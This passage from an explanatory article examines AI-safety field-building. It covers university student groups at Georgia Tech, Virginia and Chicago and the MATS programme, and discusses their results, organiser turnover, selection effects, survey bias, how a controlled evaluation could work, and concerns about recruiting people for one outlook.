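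Much of the initiative's other work was less successful. Organisers mentored six research projects but expect only two to produce something publishable, both much later than planned. Participants and organisers said they had too little time. About 40 people joined study groups for a demanding course in technical skills, but only two of them still work with the initiative. The organisers replaced the study groups with two- to three-hour workshops.

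Research projects are difficult for student groups partly because few professors work on safety. Hao and Mahajan report in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* (2025) that no professor at Georgia Tech had been actively interested in safety the year before. The organisers then met about eight professors individually, and at least six verbally promised to contribute to a safety research centre, an idea the dean of computing has approved. According to Georgia Tech, the group's members published 13 papers at leading conferences in two years.

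A student group inevitably loses members as they graduate, and its members' success in finding positions elsewhere adds to the turnover. Sett left for a doctorate at the RAND School of Public Policy, and the group lost Mahajan, an experienced organiser, to a job at METR. It now pairs each new organiser with a more experienced one and gives candidates a two-week trial before offering them a permanent role.

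At the University of Virginia, VAISI began autumn 2026 with a free dinner and took applications for introductory courses on AI safety and AI policy. The Chicago group puts more weight on giving beginners their first research project. One of its organisers thinks an early project can bring a first safety job about a year closer, though getting there would still take at least three years. The Georgia Tech organisers are less convinced, because almost all the undergraduates who volunteer for their projects have already had some contact with research. They think a first published paper on safety matters more.

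### Do programmes create careers or select people?

A programme can have impressive alumni simply because it chose impressive people. MATS reports that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 (5%) received offers. Language models screened and scored the applications, and mentors then ranked the roughly 600 remaining applicants. People who pass this selection would probably do well in many other places.

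The programmes seem to have attracted many people who were already highly motivated and heading towards safety research. In a survey of MATS alumni, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend. At Georgia Tech, almost everyone who won a competitive fellowship or seems likely to stay in the field had shown an interest in AI safety early on.

Training programmes may help even students who are already interested in AI safety, since they may still need a mentor, a reference or a first project. When alumni explained how MATS had helped them, 32 named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A stronger CV may only move someone ahead of an equally good candidate, whereas new skills add to what the field can do. Even so, employers save time if a programme has already tested the people they want to hire.

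Surveys also miss people who don't reply. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, but only 46% of alumni responded. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on how many of the others were working on alignment. Some alumni don't work on safety, including three who told MATS that they were working on making AI more capable, two of them by training new models at Anthropic.

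None of these programmes appears to have published an evaluation with a control group. The simplest design would compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, since the two groups should be similar in ability. Suppose that 18 months later 80% of the accepted group and 70% of the rejected group worked in AI safety. The programme would then have raised the share by 10 percentage points, much less than a reader might infer from the 80% alone. With 120 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference would be about 11 points, so MATS would have to combine several rounds or pool its data with other programmes.

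This comparison would show the effect only on borderline applicants. The strongest applicants might gain more, because mentors give them harder problems, or less, because they would have found jobs anyway. A lottery among all qualified applicants would also measure the effect on the strongest, but the programme would have to turn some of them away. Neither method would show whether employers could have filled the same jobs with equally good people, so researchers would have to ask the employers.

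### Recruiting for one outlook

Student groups may also narrow the field by favouring people who already share their views. VAISI states on its home page that advanced AI could arrive sooner than expected and bring existential risks. The Georgia Tech organisers plan to spend less of their course on technical problems and more on the case for AI safety. One of them wrote, in an online discussion with the Chicago organiser, about finding projects for "the most value aligned undergrads". A student who doubted that AI could cause human extinction might reasonably feel unwelcome.

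Similar preferences can affect admission to later programmes. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, MATS asked people in its 2026 application to rank the risks from AI and scored how closely their order matched a reference order. Experts disagree about which risks matter most, so this score could penalise someone who had thought carefully and reached a different conclusion, although a programme has good reason to check that applicants understand its subject.

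The groups can fairly reply that joining is voluntary and that they are open about their purpose, as a student environmental society would be. Their members also disagree with one another. The Chicago organiser expects AI to develop more slowly than most other organisers expect, and argued that groups should plan for at least five more years. Georgia Tech's members have gone on to varied employers, including Meta, the Georgia House of Representatives and the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation.

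When the Georgia Tech group ran a war game about advanced AI for staff, some senior academics took part even though they thought its assumptions were ridiculous. Introductory courses could include more of this disagreement, for instance by assigning Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on AI as a normal technology alongside the case for extreme risk. Students who still chose safety research would then know the main objections to it, and others might work on present harms instead.
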